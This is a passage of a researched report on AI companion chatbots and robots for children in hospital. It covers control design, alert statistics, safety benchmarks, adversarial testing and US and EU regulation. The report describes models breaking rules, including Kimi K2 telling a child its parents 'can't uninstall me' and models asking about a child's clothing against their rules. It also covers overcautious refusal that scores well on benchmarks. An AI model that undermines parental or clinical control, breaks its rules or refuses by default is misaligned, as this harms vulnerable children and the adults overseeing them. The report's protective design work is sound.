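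This takes one person per robot, which is reasonable during a needle procedure but impossible when 20 children are using tablets all evening. With a chatbot, live supervision mostly means an adult sitting beside a young child. Older children need a good alert system instead.

### When parents, clinicians and the child disagree

A workable rule is to let a parent, a clinician or the child immediately narrow what the companion talks about, but to require the parents and the care team to agree before widening it. Widening requires agreement because the child may learn something that nobody can take back if a topic is opened by mistake. When a topic is closed by mistake, she usually just has to wait for an adult to answer.

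If a girl's mother is happy for the companion to explain what death is but her father isn't, the companion should use the father's setting for now and bring in a nurse if the girl asks about death. This gives the most frightened adult a veto, possibly for months, so restrictions should expire, perhaps after two weeks, and a clinician should talk to both parents before renewing one. If the girl keeps asking in the meantime, the clinician should talk to her parents the same day.

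Clinicians can move too quickly. Suppose a surgeon wants the companion to start preparing a 12-year-old boy for Monday's amputation, but his parents want to tell him themselves on Saturday. The surgeon should wait. If the parents still haven't told him by Sunday morning, somebody has to speak to them urgently, but the companion must not be used to bypass them.

If a child says "stop talking about my blood," the companion should stop, even if her parents have switched on lessons about leukemia. She can't switch off alerts about danger, though. A 15-year-old may want the companion to discuss more than his parents allow, such as whether he'll be able to have children. The care team should handle his request as if he had asked a nurse, within the law where he lives.

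Some parents will restrict a companion for bad reasons. A stepfather who hits his stepson could ask the hospital to stop the companion from discussing home. Parents should therefore never be able to block conversations about danger to the child.

### Building the controls

The design below combines the precautions from earlier sections into one system. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Control of a companion starts with a record the care team keeps of what adults have told the child. An entry for a nine-year-old called Maya might read: "March 3. Her doctor told her, with both parents there, that the lump is cancer and that she needs chemotherapy. She asked if her hair would grow back. She says 'the lump', not 'tumor'."

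The companion receives only an extract with what Maya already knows, the words she uses, and whom to call. The extract omits anything adults are keeping from her. Even a line such as "outlook not yet discussed" could reveal that there is more to know, so the extract should look the same whether a child has been told everything or her parents have asked for something to be withheld.

The companion's extract from a child's medical record can go out of date in an hour. If a child relapses on Friday, a companion using Thursday's extract may cheerfully ask about her last round of chemotherapy. The software should suspend the extract after every scan until a nurse renews it, and the companion should give only general answers in the meantime. This must happen after good scans as well as bad ones, or children will learn that general answers mean bad news.

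Next come the topic permissions. Age gives a starting point, which the team and parents can then adjust for the child. This table is a draft for them to argue with:

| Subject | Under 6, with an adult present | 6 to 11 | 12 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a procedure works | An approved story | An approved explanation | The same, with more detail on request |
| What death is | A short approved answer | An approved answer and an offer to fetch an adult | Open conversation within the team's guidance |
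| The child's own outlook | The adult answers | Ask what prompted the question and offer an adult | The same, unless a person has already told the child |
| Sex and fertility | The adult answers | A simple answer and an offer to fetch a nurse | General information and a private referral |

Whatever the parents choose, the companion must not lie about the illness or keep a danger secret. The hospital should store these two rules separately from anything a parent can edit. If a father can type freely into the model's instructions, he may write "tell her she's getting better", and the model may well follow the instruction. Parents should instead choose from a list and take any other request to a nurse.

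The model's instructions then combine the child's age, the extract, the permissions, the fixed rules and the name of the nurse on duty. Stating the age helped on KORA, as it did on KIDBench. All 32 models that Herlin describes scored higher on KORA when told the age. The average gain was 26 points, but only 14 in psychological and emotional safety.

The model's instructions should name a particular nurse for it to suggest, because "talk to an adult you trust" is too vague. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About a quarter of the replies recommended a parent or family member without ruling out the one who might be responsible, and only 31% clearly named somebody outside the situation.

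Models also break rules by being friendly, so a separate program should check each reply before the child sees it. In a Czech example from Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* (2026), the companion must not ask about clothes or appearance, and the child mentions wearing a skirt. Three models asked about the skirt anyway, including two that asked what color it was.

Arif and colleagues trained a small checking model, KIDGuardLlama, to copy the scores that a much larger model gave to replies. On a five-point scale, its score matched the larger model's 80% of the time and was within one point 96% of the time. But nobody had calibrated the larger model's scores against those of human experts, so these figures measure only how well one model imitates another. KIDGuardLlama also has no information about what Maya's doctor has told her.

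A hospital's checker therefore needs its own list of what to block, including any guess about the child's outlook, a promise of secrecy, a claim to be human, and a drug dose. When it blocks a reply, the child should get a sentence the team wrote beforehand. Staff should count the blocks, because an overcautious checker would give every child who asks something difficult the same stock sentence.

An alert should go to one named person, because if it goes to "the ward", everyone may assume that someone else has answered it. If that person doesn't respond within a set time, the alert should go to a deputy. Somebody should also ring every emergency number in the system once a month. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* (2026) reports that Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a crisis line that had been disconnected since 2023.

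### One message on its way to a nurse

One evening, Maya types from her hospital bed, "my line is hot and sore. is that how people die". The central line in her chest may be infected, which is more urgent than her question about death, but a simple filter would react to the word "die".

1. The software adds the extract and permissions to her message. Maya is nine, she knows she has cancer, and the companion may explain what death is but not discuss her outlook.
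2. A detector reads the message before the model replies, so that the alert doesn't have to wait. It marks a possible infection as urgent and sends Maya's exact words to Kofi, the nurse on duty.
3. The model drafts a reply: "Don't worry, you're not going to die! Lots of children get sore lines."
4. The checker blocks this because it predicts her outlook. It also plays down a symptom that needs attention.
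5. Maya sees the team's prepared reply: "I'm glad you told me. A nurse needs to look at your line now, so I'm calling Kofi. You asked about dying too, and you can talk to him about that."
6. Kofi accepts the alert, and only then does the companion tell Maya that he is on his way. If he hasn't accepted it within two minutes, it goes to the nurse in charge.
7. Kofi examines the line and takes her temperature. Afterwards he notes in the record that she asked about dying, so that her doctor and parents can return to it.

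If the detector fails at step 2, the checker may still catch the draft, and its prepared reply also calls a nurse. If both fail, Maya gets cheerful reassurance about what may be a serious infection. Building the detector and the checker on different models would help, since two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things.

### Eighteen alerts for two emergencies

In this invented example, children in a hospital send a companion 800 messages a day, two of which need an urgent response. The detector catches 90% of urgent messages (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 98% of the others (its specificity), rates that would sound impressive.

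The detector catches 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 urgent messages a day on average and raises false alerts for 2% of the other 798, which is about 16. Staff therefore get about 18 alerts a day, and only one in ten is real. Urgent messages are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector's small error rate on the other messages produces most of the alerts.

The hospital can adjust the detector to catch more cases or to send nurses fewer alerts. The table compares the example with two alternatives, also invented, and assumes that a nurse spends five minutes on each alert.

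| Sensitivity / specificity | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Nurse time a day | Urgent messages missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 98% | 18 | 10% | 1.5 hours | 73 |
| 98% / 90% | 82 | 2% | 6.8 hours | 15 |
| 75% / 99.5% | 5 | 27% | 27 minutes | 183 |

The most sensitive setting would occupy one nurse for most of a shift, and about 49 of every 50 alerts would be false. Nurses who keep finding nothing wrong start to respond more slowly, or glance at the screen and carry on. This alarm fatigue could easily cause them to miss more real cases than the extra sensitivity would catch.

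A slower, more careful second check can cut the number of alerts. If it passes 95% of the real alerts in the original example and removes 80% of the false ones, staff get about five a day, a third of them real. But discarding the other 5% of real alerts raises the number of yearly misses from 73 to about 106. A simpler improvement is to show the child's exact words in the alert, so that a nurse can dismiss "this game is killing me" in two seconds.

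A missed message matters less if the child tries again, but the detector may miss the second message for the same reason it missed the first. A girl who writes "I want to be with Grandpa now", meaning her dead grandfather, may use the same words the next day. If the detector's errors were independent, it would catch at least one of two urgent messages 99% of the time, but repeated wording like this will often make the rate lower.

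Alerts that a company promises parents can fail to arrive. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, was supposed to notify parents of dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Some of the team's tests lasted an hour, according to Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026). If the system alerted parents in even a quarter of such cases, the chance of a dozen misses in a row would be only about 3%. The system might do better on accounts with a longer history. But a second group, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, also found that parents weren't notified in almost all of its simulated crises, according to Newsroom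 America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

Reading random conversations is a slow way for a hospital to find urgent messages that its detector missed. In the example, the detector ignores about 3,900 messages every five days, and one of them is urgent. A reviewer who read 100 of the ignored messages a day would find an urgent one about every 39 days. Random reading is still useful for finding bad replies. To test the alarm, staff should send urgent messages from a fictional patient's account at unannounced times and measure how long a nurse takes to arrive.

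### Nights and slow answers

If alerts came evenly around the clock, an eight-hour night would bring about six, including a real one on most nights. The number may well be higher, because frightened children often lie awake at night. Fewer nurses are working then, and each false alert takes one away from another patient or wakes a child who had just fallen asleep.

Families also care more about how fast a person answers than about whether AI is involved. Researchers asked 31 caregivers of children in one hospital's home palliative care program to choose between hypothetical telemedicine services. Some had only doctors and nurses, while others used AI to give immediate guidance on common questions and passed the rest to a doctor or nurse. The caregivers somewhat preferred the services without AI, but the wait for a clinician's reply accounted for about 60% of their decisions. The predicted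 share who would use a service with AI was 97.5% if a clinician replied within 6 hours, 85.9% within 24 hours, and 55.0% within 48 hours.

The researchers estimate that caregivers would, on average, choose an AI-supported service with a human reply within 6 hours over an all-human service that took 24. AI therefore looks more acceptable to these families if it gets them to a clinician sooner. The evidence is thin, since only 27% of the invited caregivers answered, all from one hospital, and they judged hypothetical services. They were also choosing help for themselves, not a companion for their child.

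A six-hour wait for a reply is far too long when a child says he wants to die, though it may be fine for a question about constipation. If a hospital can't answer urgent alerts within minutes at night, it should turn off open conversation and limit the companion to stories, music and a button that calls the nurse. For children at home, an alert has to reach an on-call nurse who can ring the family, rather than a clinic inbox that may go unread all weekend.

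### Adults who play children

Before any child uses the companion, clinicians should spend weeks trying to make it fail. Each tester who plays a child needs an age, a diagnosis, a list of what adults have told the child, and something the child is hiding. One might play a six-year-old who asks about heaven in the middle of a riddle, and another a teenager who insists that the doctor has already told him everything. Another tester should play a parent who tries to get the companion to lie.

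Even good test results leave uncertainty about how often the system fails. If the companion never lies in 300 test conversations, it could still lie in about one in 100. If the detector catches 45 of 50 urgent test messages, its real sensitivity could be from about 78% to 97%. In the earlier example, that means between about 20 and 160 missed messages a year.

A language model simulating a child can produce thousands of test conversations cheaply. Arif and colleagues had people judge 100 messages from such simulations, and the judges rated 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off, and 4% not childlike at all. The simulated children weren't seriously ill, and an ill child may say less and hint more. Simulated children are useful for running many tests, but clinicians should test the hardest cases themselves.

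### What child-safety benchmarks can add

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, which lets a hospital compare models before choosing one. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) treated children aged 7 to 12 and teenagers aged 13 to 17 as separate groups, but its 200 prompts came from collections designed with adults in mind. *SproutBench* (2025) focused on children's developmental needs.

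*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts. The share of unacceptable replies ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. A hospital shouldn't choose a model by these totals, because eight of the twelve categories concern people who use AI to harm children, for example by asking for a grooming message. In the categories closest to a companion's work, even Fable 5 failed 26% of the prompts in which a child wanted it to replace a therapist and 17% of those about emotional dependency.

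One failure would defeat any parental control. A simulated child begged Kimi K2 not to leave after the child's parents had taken away a phone because of an AI friend. The model replied that the parents "can't uninstall me from any device you can access".

CAREBench measures only whether a model says too much, so a companion that refused every question about death could get an excellent score. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues scored a program that answered everything with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request," it passed 99.9% of the time. The parents who helped set the standard disagreed with each other about 22% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, which suggests that no single threshold will suit every family.

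Herlin reports that in KORA's results, how often a model pointed children to a trusted adult explained 77% of the variation in overall safety scores. That supports building a companion around referring children to people, though the scoring may itself reward such replies. A high score also doesn't show that an adult was available to help.

Hospitals should test the finished product as well as the model inside it. KORA ran 1,144 simulated conversations with 11 popular apps and graded 47% as failing. The apps looked safer when judged by their filters, policies and parental controls than by their conversations. The conversations were short and the children simulated, so the figure is weak evidence of how many real children come to harm. But it is a good reason not to approve a companion based on its settings alone.

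### Voices, long conversations and updates

A voice companion's speech recognition can fail before any words reach the language model. In one robot trial that Hsu and colleagues reviewed, an operator had to take over because of background noise or mispronunciation. Children on a cancer ward may be even harder to understand, because they may be three years old, wearing a mask, or speaking with mouth ulcers.

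The hospital should test whether the speech recognition software correctly transcribes urgent sentences such as "I can't breathe", using recordings made with consent from children like its patients. If the software transcribes such a sentence correctly for 80% of weak voices, and the detector catches 90% of the correct transcripts, the system catches the sentence for only 72% of those voices. When the companion can't understand a child after two attempts, it should call someone, since a child whose speech has become unclear may be getting sicker.

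The tests need to cover the languages families speak. Arif and colleagues found significantly lower scores in Urdu than in English, and smaller models did especially badly. A hospital with Urdu-speaking patients therefore can't rely on English results.

Replies can also get worse as a conversation goes on, so testers should ask the same difficult question near the start, after 200 messages, and again the next day. To help prevent this, the software can send the fixed rules to the model with every message. The checker can judge each reply against those rules without seeing the earlier conversation, so that hours of friendly talk don't affect its judgment.

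Every update needs a new round of tests. Herlin reports that GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 scored lower on KORA than GPT-5.2, and that Gemini 3 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash. On CAREBench, however, GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4. A newer model may therefore be safer or less safe, and a nurse can't tell which from the version number. The contract should let the hospital keep the old version until the new one has passed. Staff should also add every serious mistake on the ward to the tests, with the child's details removed, so that the tests can catch an update that repeats it.

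### When the machine breaks down

Robots also fail in more ordinary ways. Hsu and colleagues give rates of technical problems for three trials: 9% for the Huggable bear (4 of 46), 35% in Jibb's port-needle trial (14 of 40), and 60% in Ali's emergency department trial. The problems included lost connections, delays, repeated phrases and a broken speaker. Foster and colleagues, whose team includes Ali, put the rate in Ali's trial at about one in three. They may have counted a different kind of problem, but the difference shows that researchers use the term loosely. Nine of the 13 trials reported no problems, which could mean that none occurred or that nobody recorded them.

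If a companion also raises alerts, a lost connection can stop them from reaching staff. Foster and colleagues found that the many devices on the emergency department's wireless network interfered with the robot's internet access, and a crowded ward may cause the same problem. The companion should therefore send the nurses' station a signal every minute, and the station should sound an alarm if the signal stops. Before the first conversation, a nurse should show the child the ordinary call button and let the child press it once, to learn how to get help if the screen goes dark.

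## Which laws apply

A hospital has to find out which laws govern an AI companion. The same robot can legally be a toy, a medical device, a companion chatbot or part of a hospital's care, or more than one of these at once.

### Three versions of one robot

Regulators classify a product largely by what its maker claims it is for. The same robot could therefore be classified differently depending on whether the company markets it for telling stories and playing games, reducing anxiety, or screening children for depression.

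The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products as medical devices if they are intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) describes the low-risk products that the agency does not regulate this way. The storytelling robot is marketed without health claims, so it is an ordinary consumer product. The depression screener is a medical device because screening for a disease is a medical purpose.

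The second robot's classification depends on how the company words its claim. "Promotes relaxation" is a wellness claim, while "helps treat an anxiety disorder" is a medical one. "Calms children with leukemia before a lumbar puncture" is harder to classify. Fear of a needle isn't a disorder, but the claim mentions a disease, and FDA accepts wellness claims that do so only if they are about healthy habits that may help people live well with a chronic condition. Breathing exercises might qualify, since one of FDA's examples is software that teaches them to people with migraine, but a robot that dances during a lumbar puncture probably wouldn't. The company could avoid this problem by removing "leukemia" from the brochure, and could still sell the same robot to the same ward.

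| What the maker claims | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| It entertains | Consumer product | Toy, if meant for play by children under 14 |
| It helps children relax | Wellness product, with no FDA review | Probably not a medical device |
| It treats an anxiety disorder | Medical device | Medical device |
| It screens for depression | Medical device | Medical device, and probably high-risk AI |

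The law can also treat a robot's software and its body differently. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that US law excludes wellness software from the definition of a device, whereas FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on physical wellness products. In either case, FDA hasn't checked the robot. The agency warns that wellness status doesn't show that a product is safe or effective, and hospitals shouldn't let parents believe that it does.

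Safety features can make a companion look more like a medical device. Under FDA's guidance, a product does not qualify as a wellness product if its alerts recommend specific clinical action. That condition appears in a passage about sensors that measure the body, so it may not apply to a chatbot. But a system that flags a child's sore central line as a possible infection and calls a nurse clearly has a medical function. A maker could reduce the chance of being regulated by leaving the alert out, but that would be wrong for the child. Hospitals should insist on the alert and ask FDA how it would classify the system.

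### What FDA's advisers want for children

By November 2025, FDA had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. That month the agency asked outside advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, then asked whether their answers would change for patients aged 21 or under. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the advisers considered the risk to young people substantially greater. They wanted large pediatric trials, strict limits on use and continuous oversight by clinicians, and were strongly uncomfortable with young people using such a device without a clinician.

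This advice doesn't bind FDA, and it concerned therapy for depression. The agency's definition in its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) includes uses that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals. A chatbot that finds depressed teenagers and connects them with a psychologist could well meet that definition. A companion that fetches a nurse for a child who is afraid of dying probably doesn't, because that fear isn't a psychiatric condition.

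Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether wellness and treatment can be kept apart. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that generative wellness products can remain low-risk under the existing rules. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She is surely right about children on a cancer ward. A boy may ask his companion for a joke and tell it an hour later that he wants to die, whether it is marketed for wellness or for treatment.

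### Who may hold a child's words

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient information for them. If a supplier stores conversations for a hospital, the two need a contract that limits what the supplier may do with them. A supplier that wants to use the conversations to improve its own product normally needs the family's authorization, or must first remove everything that could identify the child, which is difficult with open-ended conversation.

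HIPAA usually lets parents see a child's records. Exceptions apply when a parent has agreed that the child may speak to a clinician in confidence, and when a clinician reasonably believes that the parent is abusing the child. State law can also change what parents may see. A hospital that promises children some confidentiality should get the parents' agreement in writing before the first conversation, since the promise may have little legal force without it.

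The children's online privacy law, COPPA, applies to commercial online services that are directed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting information from them. These services need a parent's verifiable consent, and the parent can review what they have collected and have it deleted. Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 added voiceprints and facial templates to the protected information. Nonprofit hospitals are generally exempt, but their suppliers usually aren't. It is less clear how COPPA applies to a supplier that acts only on a hospital's instructions, so the contract should say how the supplier will handle a parent's request to read everything it has collected.

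These laws leave a large gap. If a 14-year-old tells a hospital's chatbot that her back hurts, HIPAA protects the message. If she goes home and types the same words into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA doesn't apply because no hospital is involved, and COPPA doesn't apply because she is over 12. Only state law, general consumer law and the company's own promises protect that second message.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

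The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A generative companion that remembers a child from one day to the next fits this definition. The scripted Haru in Berlin, which met each child once, probably doesn't, and neither does LOVOT, which can't hold a conversation.

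The law has three exemptions, and none is for hospitals. One covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's operations. A hospital could have trouble claiming this exemption, because keeping a lonely child company is hard to describe as an operational purpose. Another covers video game characters that can talk only about the game. The third covers voice-controlled speakers, provided they don't sustain a relationship or tend to produce an emotional response, but most companions are meant to do those things.

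Anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in California counts as its operator, so both the hospital and the supplier could be operators. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

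Most of this suits a hospital. The duty to refer applies to suicidal thoughts, not to every mention of death, so the law doesn't require a hospital to show a crisis line to a girl who asks whether her hamster felt pain when it died. But a boy who says he wants to kill himself must get the crisis referral even if a nurse has been called and is already at his bedside.

California's law also protects users only against mistaking a machine for a person. If a child thinks she is talking to a robot while a hidden operator listens, the law does not require anyone to tell her.

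In September 2026 California added stricter rules through Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which amends the earlier law's list of duties. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor. A children's hospital already knows its patients' ages. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law also sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

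That last duty could cause trouble on a ward, because the parent may be the person hurting the child. Hospitals need legal advice on this before the law takes effect, which would be on January 1, 2027 under California's usual rule. In any case, an alert should reach the nurse no later than the parent.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's 2025 law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start a conversation unprompted, while California's definition does not. Robin works in both states, so a change to its memory could matter more in New York. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of laws. A Senate draft that Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block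 unsafe models* would override state AI laws, but hospitals can't rely on that unless it passes.

### The European Union

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the maker's intended purpose. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. A robot that screens for depression would almost certainly need this assessment.

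The AI Act adds rules about what the software does, whatever its maker calls it. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits a person's vulnerability because of age or disability, if this distorts their behavior in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that persuaded a boy to hide his pain so they could keep playing might break this rule. One that told a girl it would be proud of her for accepting an optional injection in her knee probably wouldn't, because the injection does her no significant harm. Telling her that would still be wrong, so hospitals can't rely on the ban to keep a companion from manipulating children.

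The Act also bans AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The robot Haru estimates a child's state from expression and tone of voice. A child in a hospital bed is neither at work nor at school, so the ban doesn't apply to her. But the nurse beside her is at work, so Haru shouldn't infer emotions from the nurse's face. When a hospital teacher gives a lesson, the safest course is to turn the feature off. The ban doesn't cover a chatbot that guesses a child's mood only from typed words, because text isn't biometric data.

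Where emotion recognition is allowed, the Act classifies it as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including emotion recognition, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission has separately proposed easing the Act's requirements for medical devices, so the 2028 date may matter less for them.

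Haru's current service in Seville is due to run until 2027 and could end before the Act's high-risk duties begin. The hospital can already ask Honda, by contract, for the records and controls those duties will require. It must already tell families that the robot detects emotions, because the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026.

### Enforcement, and what happens to the data

Enforcement has so far concentrated on consumer chatbots. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users, and no court has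 decided the claims. If the states win, a supplier that calls its companion "safe for children" but can't support the claim could face similar suits.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Both actions are investigations and do not establish that anyone broke the law.

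Hospitals rarely ask a supplier who would get the children's conversations if the company failed, but Character.AI's bankruptcy raised that question. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The sale announced in December, for more than $32 million, would give the buyer adults' data but not the data of users under 18.

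When a company runs out of money, keeping children's data out of a sale is better than selling it, but the company still has to store the old conversations, pay to secure them and eventually destroy them.

US bankruptcy law gives customers some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer of personal information, the company can't simply sell that information, and a court may have to hear from an independent privacy ombudsman before approving a sale. This protection depends partly on a policy that the company wrote itself. A hospital can protect the conversations better by keeping them on its own servers, forbidding the supplier to treat them as an asset, and requiring the supplier to return or delete its copies when the contract ends. It should also test the deletion while the supplier still has staff to carry it out.

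### Would a ban for minors reach the ward?

The strictest proposal in the United States is the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in April 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Hawley, argues that companions have exposed children to sexual content and encouraged them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill still awaited a Senate vote in June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

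The committee's version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and that also show affection, invite emotional disclosures, or present themselves as a lasting character. A chatbot that a sick child confides in fits this definition. Companions whose replies are fully predetermined fall outside it, and a robot that speaks only an operator's words should too.

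The bill has no medical exemption. However, it applies only to companions that somebody makes "publicly available to end consumers". The original version covered anyone who made a chatbot available to individuals in the United States, which would have included a hospital. Under the new wording, the result depends on how the child gets access:

- If a hospital runs its own companion for patients on the ward, the ban probably doesn't apply.
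- If a hospital gives discharged patients a login to the same companion, it probably still doesn't apply, because the public can't sign up.
- If a company sells one companion to both hospitals and families, it would have to refuse minors in the family version. The hospital version would be safer legally as a separate product.
- If a nurse opens a consumer companion on her own tablet for a child, the ban would apply to the company that offers it.

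The ban probably wouldn't apply to a supervised hospital companion, but it could still cause a hospital to lose one. A small supplier may need sales to families to stay in business, and it could stop working with children altogether rather than risk a penalty of $250,000 per violation.

The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) proposed a different kind of ban. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he worried that it could amount to a total ban for minors. His worry was reasonable, because even the best model in the CAREBench tests gave some unacceptable replies, and no hospital could have promised that a generative companion was incapable of giving one.

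### Should hospitals have an exemption?

The best argument for an exemption is that the main reasons for a ban are weaker in a hospital. One concern in the GUARD Act's findings is chatbots that simulate human interaction "without accountability". On a well-run ward, a named nurse answers the alerts, the hospital can lose its license, and parents know who is responsible. A child in isolation also has fewer other sources of company than a healthy child. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues more broadly that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. The trials of generative companions don't provide enough evidence for that claim, but a ban without an exemption would make better evidence harder to collect.

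One argument against exempting "health" companions is that companies could exploit the exemption. A company could sign a contract with one clinic, add a breathing exercise and then sell the product to any teenager in the country. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to get key products exempted from state chatbot rules. Supervision is also expensive, so a company could promise it and provide too little. At FDA's meeting, one adviser asked how to stop companies from meeting a requirement for human oversight with too few people. Seriously ill children may also be the users most vulnerable to a bad companion, and they would lose little if lawmakers waited to create an exemption, since no trial has yet shown that a generative companion helps them.

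An exemption is still worth having, provided it depends on supervision rather than a medical label. It should cover only companions that a licensed hospital provides to its own patients, with a named clinician on duty whenever a child can use them. The hospital should report serious incidents to a regulator, and the supplier shouldn't be able to use the children's conversations for any other product. The exemption should lift only the ban, so the rules on honesty, self-harm and privacy still apply. It should also expire after about five years unless trials have found a benefit.

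The GUARD Act's current wording comes close to exempting supervised companions that never leave the hospital, but only by accident. The exemption depends on whether the public can buy the companion, so it would also cover hospitals that don't supervise the child's use. Lawmakers who want to protect sick children should make supervision an explicit condition of the exemption.
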